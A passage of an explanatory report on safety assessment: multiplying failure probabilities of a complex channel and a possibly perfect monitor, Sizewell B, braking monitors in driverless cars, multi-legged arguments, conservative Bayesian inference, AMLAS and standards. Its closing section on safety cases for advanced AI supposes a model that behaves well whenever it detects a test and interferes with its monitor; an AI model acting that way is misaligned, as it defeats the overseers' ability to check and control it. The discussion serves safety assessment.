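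Suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and the monitor catches 90, which leaves 10 accidents. After retraining, the controller makes only 40 dangerous mistakes, but the monitor catches just 25 of them, so accidents rise to 15. Retraining removed many of the obvious mistakes that the monitor caught and added a few that it misses. A developer who tests only the new controller would see an improvement and release it, so each update requires a new test of the controller and monitor together.

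## Calculating the failure probability of two combined channels

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually wrong, because the channels tend to fail on the same demands. Littlewood and Rushby describe an exception for pairs in which one channel is so simple that it may have no dangerous fault. The pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at most the other channel's pfd times the simple channel's probability of imperfection, plus an allowance for faults that affect both. In a car, the program that decides when to brake may be simple enough for this calculation, but the sensors that supply its data are not, and they probably account for most of the remaining risk.

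### Sizewell B

The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when one of the two researchers helped assess Sizewell B's two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down alone. Channel A, the complex software-based primary system, only had to reach a pfd of 10⁻³, although the two together needed 10⁻⁷. Channel B is the simple, hard-wired secondary system, which might have no design faults. Hardware in both channels can also wear out, but Littlewood and Rushby leave this out of the calculation because engineers understand it better and expect it to matter less.

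Because B is simpler, it covers fewer faults than A. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, a minister said that the primary system would protect against all faults in the reactor and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". Only A therefore protects against the rarest faults, and the calculation below applies only to demands that B can handle. Relying on A alone for the other demands may be acceptable because they are so rare. If a fault that only A covers occurs once in 10,000 years, and A fails on one demand in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected once in 10 million years.

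Regulators still favor this arrangement. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, judged that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity in a later reactor design.

### Why the two numbers multiply

Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. There are four possible cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
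| A handles the demand | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe, because B acts | The system may fail |

Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about the last case, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The final step is valid only if the two events are independent. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains a closely related model with two urns. The first urn holds a ball for every demand the plant could encounter, and a ball is black if A fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every version of B that a comparable team could have built with the same methods, and a ball is black if that version is imperfect. Building B is a draw from the second urn, and each demand is a draw from the first. Neither draw affects the other,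 so the probability that both balls are black is the product of the probabilities for each draw.

A finished channel either has a fault or doesn't, but the second urn also lets us interpret pB as the share of such channels that would have one.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is invalid if B is merely reliable. Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B on one in 100, and B's failures include all of A's. The pair then fails on one demand in 1,000, so B adds nothing, but multiplying gives one in 100,000. The formula for two fallible channels includes a covariance because B's failure, unlike its imperfection, depends on the demand, and a demand on which A fails is probably a difficult one.

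The product is an average of two very different cases. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², there is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails through a design fault, and a 1% chance that the system's pfd is as high as 10⁻³. If a manufacturer installs the same B in a million cars and B is imperfect, all of them are affected.

A "perfect" channel never has a critical failure, though it may depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways. A correct proof is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Even one failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developer must then replace the whole channel.

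### What the assessor does not know

The derivation treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has to estimate them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty) from the assessor's ignorance about it (epistemic uncertainty). Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair, but someone unsure whether a coin is fair can learn more by tossing it. Similarly, an assessor can learn more about pA by testing A, but still can't predict whether A will fail on the next demand.

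The assessor needs the average of pA × pB over the possible values of pA and pB, weighted by how likely they are. This can be much larger than the product of the two averages. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the reactor well, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³, and a 10% chance that they did not, in which case both are a hundred times higher. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and their product is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is about 10⁻⁴, roughly eight times as much, because both probabilities are high in the same case.

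Littlewood and Rushby argue that only a common cause gives the assessor a good reason to link the two estimates. If A does badly on some kinds of demand, this is no reason to doubt that B is perfect, since a proof about B covers every demand equally. A misunderstood safety requirement would be a reason, and so would a part that both channels share. They let C be the probability of such a common fault and assume that, if there is one, the system fails on every demand. This gives

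P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB when there is no common fault. For C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the result is

10⁻⁵ + 0.99999 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

Testing can support a PA of 10⁻³. Littlewood and Rushby consider PB values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience estimating PB.

Littlewood and Rushby base their value for C on claim limits. British assessors commonly refuse to accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good the evidence looks. Guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think the probability of a common fault could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but they use 10⁻⁵ to cover any remaining links between the assessor's estimates.

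The choice matters a great deal. If better evidence reduced both PA and PB to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵, a hundred times Sizewell B's target. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either people should be sceptical of such strict targets, or the formula is too crude to support them because C combines real common faults with links between beliefs. Both explanations have merit, but the first seems more important. To claim 10⁻⁷, an assessor would need to be almost certain that nobody had misunderstood the requirements.

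### When the monitor acts without cause

If either channel can shut down a reactor, either can also shut it down needlessly. The possibility that channel B is perfect also reduces this risk, because a perfect B never acts without cause. If an imperfect B would cause F needless shutdowns an hour, the expected rate from B is F times the probability that B is imperfect in this respect.

Littlewood and Rushby extend this to aircraft, where a complex operational channel often runs all the time and a simple monitor raises an alarm when something is wrong. Another subsystem, or the crew, then takes over. The operational channel has no separate demands, so they use hourly rates:

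dangerous failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

needless alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B × P₂

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| F_A | Rate at which the operational channel breaks a safety requirement |
| F_B | Rate of needless alarms if the monitor is imperfect in this respect |
| P₁ | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure |
| P₂ | Probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it raise a needless alarm |
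| M₁, M₂ | Rates of dangerous failures and needless alarms caused by shared parts, such as sensors |

Suppose the operational channel fails dangerously once in a million hours. A monitor with P₁ = 10⁻³ reduces the rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour, plus M₁. To find the total risk, the assessor multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it would cause and adds the results. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if needless alarms are dangerous. About 10⁻³ may be enough if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a needless alarm.

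Aviation guidelines already allow a similar trade. A system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, can have an operational channel built only to level C if its monitor meets level A.

Two incidents show that a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on what it checks. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft relied on whichever seemed healthier. That computer was producing correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, giving an earlier warning with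 little risk of false alarms.

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor worked as its designers had specified, but its rule was a poor guide to whether the electronics had failed. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset of part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

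### Can a car's braking monitor be perfect?

The braking monitor in the earlier example compares the gap d with the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/12, and brakes if the gap is too short. An engineer can prove that the program makes this comparison correctly for every d and v, even with rounding, so a low probability of imperfection is believable for this logic.

A claim of perfection is not believable for the monitor as a whole, because d comes from sensors. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a monitor's measurements match reality varies from one demand to the next, so it is a matter of reliability rather than perfection. For example, a lidar that works in clear weather may miss a pedestrian in fog.

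*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives a more general reason. A guard, meaning a program that permits or blocks an action, must make the same decision in any two situations that give it the same readings. If an empty unlit road and the side of a dark lorry produce identical readings, the guard is certain to stop for the lorry only if it also stops for the empty road. Another sensor helps if its readings differ between the two situations.

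The formula shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of the learned detector's failures in which the monitor's sensors miss the obstacle too. Then the chance that the car fails to brake is at most

PA × (s + PB)

where PB now covers only the monitor's decision logic. With PA and PB both at 10⁻³ and perfect sensors, this is 10⁻⁶. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector missed about 28% of the objects within 10 metres that the camera detector had missed. Using that figure for s gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, and perfect logic would hardly improve it. Their data come from single frames rather than braking demands, so the true s may be much lower. But even if s were 1%, the sensors would contribute ten times as much to the risk as the logic.

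Researchers who assess cars make a similar distinction. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts protection software that may be free of faults with a car's driving software, which "cannot be expected to be fault-free". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers a monitor whose sensor uses machine learning, and recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards. It also warns against the sensor and the guard relying on similar input data.

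An assessor therefore has to measure how reliable the monitor is on the road. This is hard because, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of the traffic. In the paper's invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, missing two hazards and intervening needlessly twice. A log that records only the total of four failures doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad show that such a log can make even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously dangerously optimistic.

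### Doing without C

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, object that C is very hard to estimate and that the system's pfd can never be lower than C. They instead use a rule that needs only separate beliefs about each channel, multiplying the two claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The product can reach 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of these claims is wrong. The chance of that is at most 10% (5% + 5%), so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

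This avoids estimating how the two beliefs are linked, but the possibility of a misunderstood requirement has not gone away. It is now part of each 5% doubt. The rule also puts no limit on how bad the system might be in the remaining 10% of cases. With the same beliefs, the average pfd could be as high as 0.05, because both doubts might concern a single case in which A always fails and B is imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB below 10⁻¹, the formula limits the average to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10⁻⁵, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

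Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic estimates and hope that this makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the product is a safe bound on the average pfd if each estimate is at least one standard deviation above the assessor's average for that channel. If the standard deviations are four times the averages, the bound is 25 times the product of the averages. The method works only when one of the numbers is a probability of imperfection. Zhao and colleagues have seen people make the same argument about two fallible channels, but know of no rigorous way to support it.

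### Channels that are nearly perfect

Testing can never show that a channel is perfect, because one with a tiny pfd would pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is no more than some very small number ε. With pB now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect. The system can fail only if B fails, and a quasi-perfect B fails with probability at most ε. The second term is the same as before, and setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's result.

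One way to choose ε is to make a failure unlikely over the system's whole life. A reactor might have two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε has to be about 10⁻⁴. A fleet of a million cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year for ten years and meeting one demand every 1,000 miles, would have 100 million demands. For the same chance of no failure, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰. By the 3/p rule, showing this by testing alone would take 30 billion failure-free demands, 300 times as many as the fleet would meet in those ten years.

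Zhao and colleagues compare the two models for ε = 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. In the weak case, the assessor is also 95% confident that B had at least a 22% chance of being perfect before testing. The 22% is loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which six of the 27 programs never failed. In the strong case, the chance is at least 90%. The table gives the system pfd that each model supports with at least 85% confidence. The last column applies the 3/p rule to B's tests alone, since the system cannot fail more often than B does.

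| Failure-free tests of B | Weak belief, perfect model | Weak belief, quasi-perfect model | Strong belief, perfect model | Strong belief, quasi-perfect model | Tests of B alone, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

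The perfect model's result soon stops improving, because more tests cannot rule out a very small pfd. The quasi-perfect model gives a much better result after 10 million tests, but by then the tests of B support a stronger claim without either model. This comparison is rough, because the last column uses a different kind of confidence. The models are most useful with fewer tests, when the result depends mainly on what the assessor believed beforehand. After 1,000 tests, the result from the weak belief is barely better than the 10⁻⁴ already claimed for A, while the result from the strong belief is about 20 times better.

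A reviewer of the paper objected to this dependence on belief, asking why assessors who are unwilling to describe their beliefs in full would commit to a few numbers, when the legal consequences of being wrong are the same. Zhao and colleagues reply that a few numbers are much easier to justify than a complete distribution, and that an assessor who cannot justify even those should decline to make the claim. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain where the numbers should come from. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest counting how many similar systems, verified in the same way, proved free of safety faults after long use, though that record is presumably still short for braking monitors in driverless cars.

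## Combining evidence from tests, proofs and field data in a safety case

Engineers use "diversity" to mean both combining protections and combining evidence, so the two are easy to confuse. A second braking channel makes the car safer by guarding against failures of the car. A second study of the same channel does not change the car, but it may give an assessor better reason to believe a claim about it, which helps guard against mistakes by the people who approve the car.

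Combining evidence is most useful when the pieces rest on different assumptions. In one example below, adding a statistical test to a proof raises an assessor's confidence from 90% to 98% if the assumptions behind them fail independently, but doesn't raise it at all if they always fail together.

### A short safety case for the brakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a top claim, such as this one:

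On mapped city streets without snow or ice, the car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 10,000 obstacles.

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims that people can check, each of which needs evidence. It should also record the doubts that the evidence leaves open.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Unresolved doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 20,000 obstacles. | 60,000 independent recorded demands without a miss | The recordings may show too few people in dark coats. |
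| The braking program orders braking whenever the measured gap is too short. | A proof that a second program has checked | The specification may ignore a person lying in the road. |
| The brakes fall short of the assumed deceleration on fewer than 1 in 20,000 demands. | 60,000 stops on wet and dry roads without a shortfall | The test cars may have had newer tyres than customers' cars. |
| Each software release is at least as good as the one the engineers tested. | A fresh run of the proof and the recorded tests, plus reports from the road | Nobody may notice a missed obstacle if there was no crash. |

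The two numerical allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, so each test has to run for 60,000 demands, twice the 30,000 that the top claim would need by itself. Combining the claims also lowers confidence. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all four are true is only 81%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the assessor would have to be nearly 99% confident in each claim.

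Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note that engineers can reuse the structure of a good argument as a template. This saves a lot of work, but it is dangerous if the template doesn't suit the new system. For example, a template for brakes on a test track might not include a claim about pedestrians.

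### Arguments with two legs

A two-legged argument supports one claim in two separate ways. The assessors of Sizewell B's protection software used one, and a British defence standard suggested pairing a proof with a statistical test. Until the early 2000s, nobody had a theory of how much confidence the second leg added. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) began to develop one in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

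Consider the test first. If a system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, an assessor who started with no opinion can be 99% confident that its pfd is below 10⁻³. That assumes the test demands were independent and representative of real use. Let α be the doubt that remains when this assumption is true, here 1%, and let p be the chance that the assumption is false. If the assessor takes the pessimistic view that a false assumption means a false claim, then

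doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

If p is also 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice what the test alone suggested. More testing reduces α, but the doubt can never fall below p.

The proof has a different weakness. It establishes the claim with certainty if the specification is right, and the assessor pessimistically gives it no weight if the specification is wrong. Suppose the specification is wrong with probability p_B, and let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. When only the specification is wrong, the test still supports the claim with doubt α. When both assumptions are false, nothing does. So for the two legs together,

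doubt ≤ α(p_B − r) + r

Bloomfield and Littlewood's example sets both α and the chance that each assumption is false at 10%. The test alone then gives 81% confidence, and the proof alone gives 90%. The table applies their formulas to different values of r. The figures for two tests use their cautious rule that two valid tests give no more confidence than one.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two tests | Confidence from a proof and a test |
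| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the second leg adds nothing. This could easily happen with the car if the testers judge the results against the specification used in the proof, because a rule that ignores objects under 30 cm tall would then undermine both legs. If the testers instead ask whether a careful driver would have braked, the two legs no longer both depend on the specification being right.

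Even then, Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assuming independence is reasonable. If an assessor discovers that the test demands were unrealistic, this suggests that the developers misunderstood the car's surroundings, and perhaps wrote the wrong specification. They also mention a study of physicists, who measured constants such as the speed of light in different laboratories for over a century and still overstated their accuracy, even though physicists know their subject better than most engineers know theirs.

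A developer could try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to be false together, but safer assumptions are usually weaker, so each leg would need more evidence. A proof leg and a test leg are also linked, because a single test failure refutes the claim of perfection and so invalidates the proof leg. The test leg might still support its own claim, but it would need about 6,600 successful demands instead of 4,603.

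### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that favourable evidence can lower confidence in a safety claim. They built a more detailed model of a proof and a test, in which both the specification and the oracle (the program or person that decides whether each test result is a failure) might be wrong. They assumed pessimistically that any system passes a proof against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

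With many sets of beliefs, the model behaves as expected. In one example each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and the two together leave 4.5%. But another example gives these results:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

An assessor who has seen the test results should become less confident on learning that the proof succeeded, even though a successful proof would raise confidence if it were the only evidence.

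The arithmetic is correct. Of 100,000 systems that match the assessor's initial beliefs, about 78,000 would pass the tests, by the model's figures. Only about 29 of these would have a pfd above 10⁻³, nearly all because both the specification and the oracle were wrong. Most of the 78,000 are very reliable but not perfect, and an imperfect system almost never passes a proof against a correct specification, so only about 880 pass both the tests and the proof. The 29 bad systems are still among them, because every system passes the proof when the specification is wrong. The share of bad systems among those that pass therefore rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.3% after the proof.

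The example depends on an assessor with odd beliefs, who is 99.97% sure that the specification is right yet gives the system less than a 1% chance of being perfect. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts think this way. They also looked for the reverse case, in which adding tests to a successful proof does harm, but found none.

The same reasoning applies to a single leg. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long run makes it more likely that the oracle is broken. Engineers can guard against this with little effort by planting known faults and checking that the tests and the proof catch them. For example, if a car passes every test in a simulator, engineers should check that the simulator can report a crash.

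### What failure-free driving adds to a prior belief

Engineers usually form a view of a car's safety before they have evidence from the road. Bayesian inference expresses that view as probabilities and updates them with each mile driven. As with the two-channel models, nobody can justify a complete description of the assessor's beliefs, and when deaths are very rare, the details invented to complete it can determine the result.

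Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few beliefs. It then considers every complete description that agrees with them and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues apply it to the problem from Kalra and Paddock's study, which is to show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their assessor needs two beliefs:

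- Before road testing, there is a probability θ that the car has reached its engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than the human one.
- The death rate cannot be lower than some tiny value, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can always fail.

Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the goal, so ε = p/100. In the worst case that fits these beliefs, the car either just meets its goal or is barely more dangerous than a human driver, since that is the kind of unsafe car that test driving is slowest to expose. After n miles without a death,

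confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9 and n = 69 million, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.99 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.47. The confidence is then 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

| Belief before driving that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior belief | 275 million |

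At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet covers 69 million miles in about four months. But most of the confidence in the first row came from what the assessor believed before any driving. The assessor began with odds of 9 to 1 that the car was excellent and needed 19 to 1, so the driving only had to roughly double the odds. By the same formula, an assessor who began at even odds would need about 273 million miles, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

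The method is only as good as the case for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong belief could come from a simple safety subsystem verified by conventional means. This is plausible for a subsystem that stops the car when a computer fails. It seems much harder to justify being 90% sure that a car which relies on learned perception is 100 times safer than a human driver. For a vehicle on a farm or in a warehouse, the beliefs can be more modest. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who is 90% sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support the claim.

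After 43 deaths, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method and 79 billion with the conservative one. The conservative method needs more because the assessor stated no belief about death rates between the goal and the claim. In the worst case, the car is therefore either 100 times safer than a human driver or not safe enough, and 43 deaths in 5 billion miles are strong evidence that it is not safe enough.

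The method can also carry evidence over from one software release to the next. Suppose the old release drove 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that it met the goal. The number of extra miles that the new release needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Extra miles without a death |
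| --- | --- |
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | More than 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% about an update adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The new release then needs more than the 69 million miles that the old one needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old release's safety and has only a comparison for the new one. A developer who wants to rely on old mileage therefore needs good evidence about what each update changed.

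The beliefs that give the lowest confidence that the death rate is below the limit are different from those that give the highest expected death rate. An assessor who tries to be cautious by using the same worst case for both calculations can therefore end up too optimistic.

Developers can use the method to plan a gradual launch. Salako and Muhammad describe later work in which a small fleet drives first, to limit the harm if the car is worse than expected, and its safe miles then justify a larger fleet.

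### AMLAS, stage by stage

The methods described so far combine existing evidence. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) specifies what evidence developers should collect while they build a learned component. Paterson and colleagues at the University of York explain its six stages using a stop-sign detector as an example.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Stop-sign detector |
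| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements follow from those of the whole car. | It must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. |
| 2. Requirements | The targets for the network express the same safety requirements. | Its mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. | The images come from suitable roads and cameras, with correct labels and enough stop signs. |
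| 4. Learning | The way they trained the network suits the requirements. | They can explain their choice of network and training method. |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on inputs that it did not see in training. | They test it on a separate set of images. |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the safety requirements inside the real car. | They test it with the car's own camera, computer and braking software. |

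At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template for that part of the argument, and the completed templates form the safety case for the component. The developers often have to return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may need to tighten the requirements and collect more foggy images.

The numbers in the first stage come from the driving task. The developers estimate how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles and divide that by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives an acceptable chance of missing one sign. The car sees each sign in many frames, so they can work out in how many of those frames the detector has to find it. They get the 80 metres from the car's top speed and how well it brakes on a bad road.

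Translating these requirements into targets for a network can leave out important details. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes into one score, so a network could reach 0.90 by doing well on two of these and poorly on the third. Paterson and colleagues say the developers must show that a network with the target score meets all the original requirements.

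The requirements also need careful reading. If 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it by detecting 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never detecting the twentieth, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. Another requirement allows false detections in up to 1% of frames, which is up to six a minute for a camera that takes 10 frames a second. The software that receives these detections must therefore not brake in response to a detection in only one frame.

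The robustness requirement lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These make 1,728 combinations, so even a few dozen test images for each would be a large collection. The list leaves out snow and any condition that nobody thought of.

AMLAS covers networks that developers train on labelled data before release, but not large language models or networks that keep learning on the road. It also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car are already correct, so a mistake in them would pass through all six stages.

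### Standards and regulations

The main standards all require several kinds of evidence, but they differ in what the evidence is about.

| Document | Subject | Evidence it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600, an American standard, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that show whether its claims still hold |
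| ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from December 2024 | AI components in road vehicles | An argument based on safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring after release |
| The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, second issue, 2024 | Learned components that assist or work with people in aviation | "Learning assurance" for the data and training, explanations of outputs, and measures to limit the remaining risk |
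| The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems | The vehicle and its manufacturer | An audit of safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from service |

UL 4600 lists hazards and common mistakes that a developer has to address or explain why they don't apply, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. This makes it flexible enough for a new kind of vehicle, but two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same car. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component in more detail and is closer to AMLAS. It supplements the older car standards on malfunctions (ISO 26262) and on hazards that arise when everything works as designed (ISO 21448).

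The European aviation agency's paper is guidance rather than law. The agency published its first formal proposals on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote on its draft regulation in June 2026. An earlier UN regulation, in force since 2021, covers only automated lane keeping but already combines audits with physical tests.

None of this explains how to combine a proof, a set of test results and a fleet's mileage into one number. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues complained that the standards of the time gave only high-level principles and left the methods open to interpretation. The newer documents cover data and training in more detail, but the complaint still seems fair when it comes to combining evidence.

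### Evidence about the system or about the model?

When a developer with a limited budget has to choose between studying the neural network and studying the protections around it, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) favours the protections. Testing alone cannot support very strict claims, so engineers justify their trust in critical software partly by understanding almost completely how it works, and nobody understands a neural network that well.

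They therefore want the safety case to rely as little as possible on the learned component. Simpler guards should monitor it, and if a guard itself needs machine learning, a simpler or different system should monitor that guard. The last guard in the chain should be conventional software that engineers fully understand. Engineers have long used a similar approach for bought-in software of unknown quality.

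Perception is again the weak point, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, because a guard may need machine learning to locate a pedestrian. They suggest reducing the trust placed in such a guard by using different kinds of sensor or by dividing the operational design domain into small parts. They accept that real systems will also need some evidence about the learned parts, and describe a spectrum from full trust in those parts to none.

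Others put more weight on the model itself. Bensalem and colleagues consider it mandatory to understand how well the learned component performs. They would analyse the whole system first and then the component in detail, because either analysis alone can miss something. They agree that a neural network is unlikely to be perfect, since failures are so easy to find. They would therefore establish a statistical limit on its failure rate and work out what this means for the whole system. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, add that tests of the finished network are not enough and want evidence from every stage, beginning with how the developers collected the data.

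A calculation shows why each side depends on the other. Suppose the car is allowed to miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. With no guard, the developer needs 30,000 demands without a miss to show that the detector meets this limit. A guard that catches 90% of the detector's misses would let the detector miss 1 in 1,000, which takes only 3,000 demands to show. But the developer also has to show that the guard catches 90% of those misses, which takes about 30 misses by the 3/p rule. If the detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, collecting 30 misses will take about 30,000 demands, so the guard makes the car safer but doesn't reduce the testing needed to support the claim.

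The developer can save effort in two ways. The first is to prove something about the guard, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer and which works well for the guard's decision logic. The second is to study the detector closely enough to produce misses on purpose, by searching recordings or generating difficult images, and then check whether the guard catches them. This requires detailed evidence about the model. These misses may differ from those on the road, but testing the guard on them is the quickest way to discover that it overlooks the same people as the detector.

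The more a guard depends on learned perception, the more evidence its developer needs about the models. Bloomfield and Rushby's position is almost entirely right for a warehouse robot that stops when a gate opens. But a safety case for a car in a city would leave out the most likely cause of an accident if it included little about the detector.

### Safety cases for advanced AI models

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, containment restricts what it can reach, and monitoring tracks what it does. A safety case covering all three protections needs evidence about each of them and about whether they fail together.

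Overall confidence depends heavily on the structure of the argument. If an assessor is 90% confident in each of the three and the doubts are independent, overall confidence is about 73% when the model is safe only if all three work, and 99.9% when any one of them is enough. The 99.9% figure would be far too high if a single weakness could defeat all three, for example if a model behaved well whenever it detected a test and could also interfere with its monitor.

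*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim had to be true for the argument to hold. The researchers expect it to be very hard to reach high confidence in the individual claims, particularly those that require judgements about the future, and even harder to reach it for a complete safety case. They suggest that supporting the same claim with several diverse arguments might increase confidence.

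## Deciding which method to improve next

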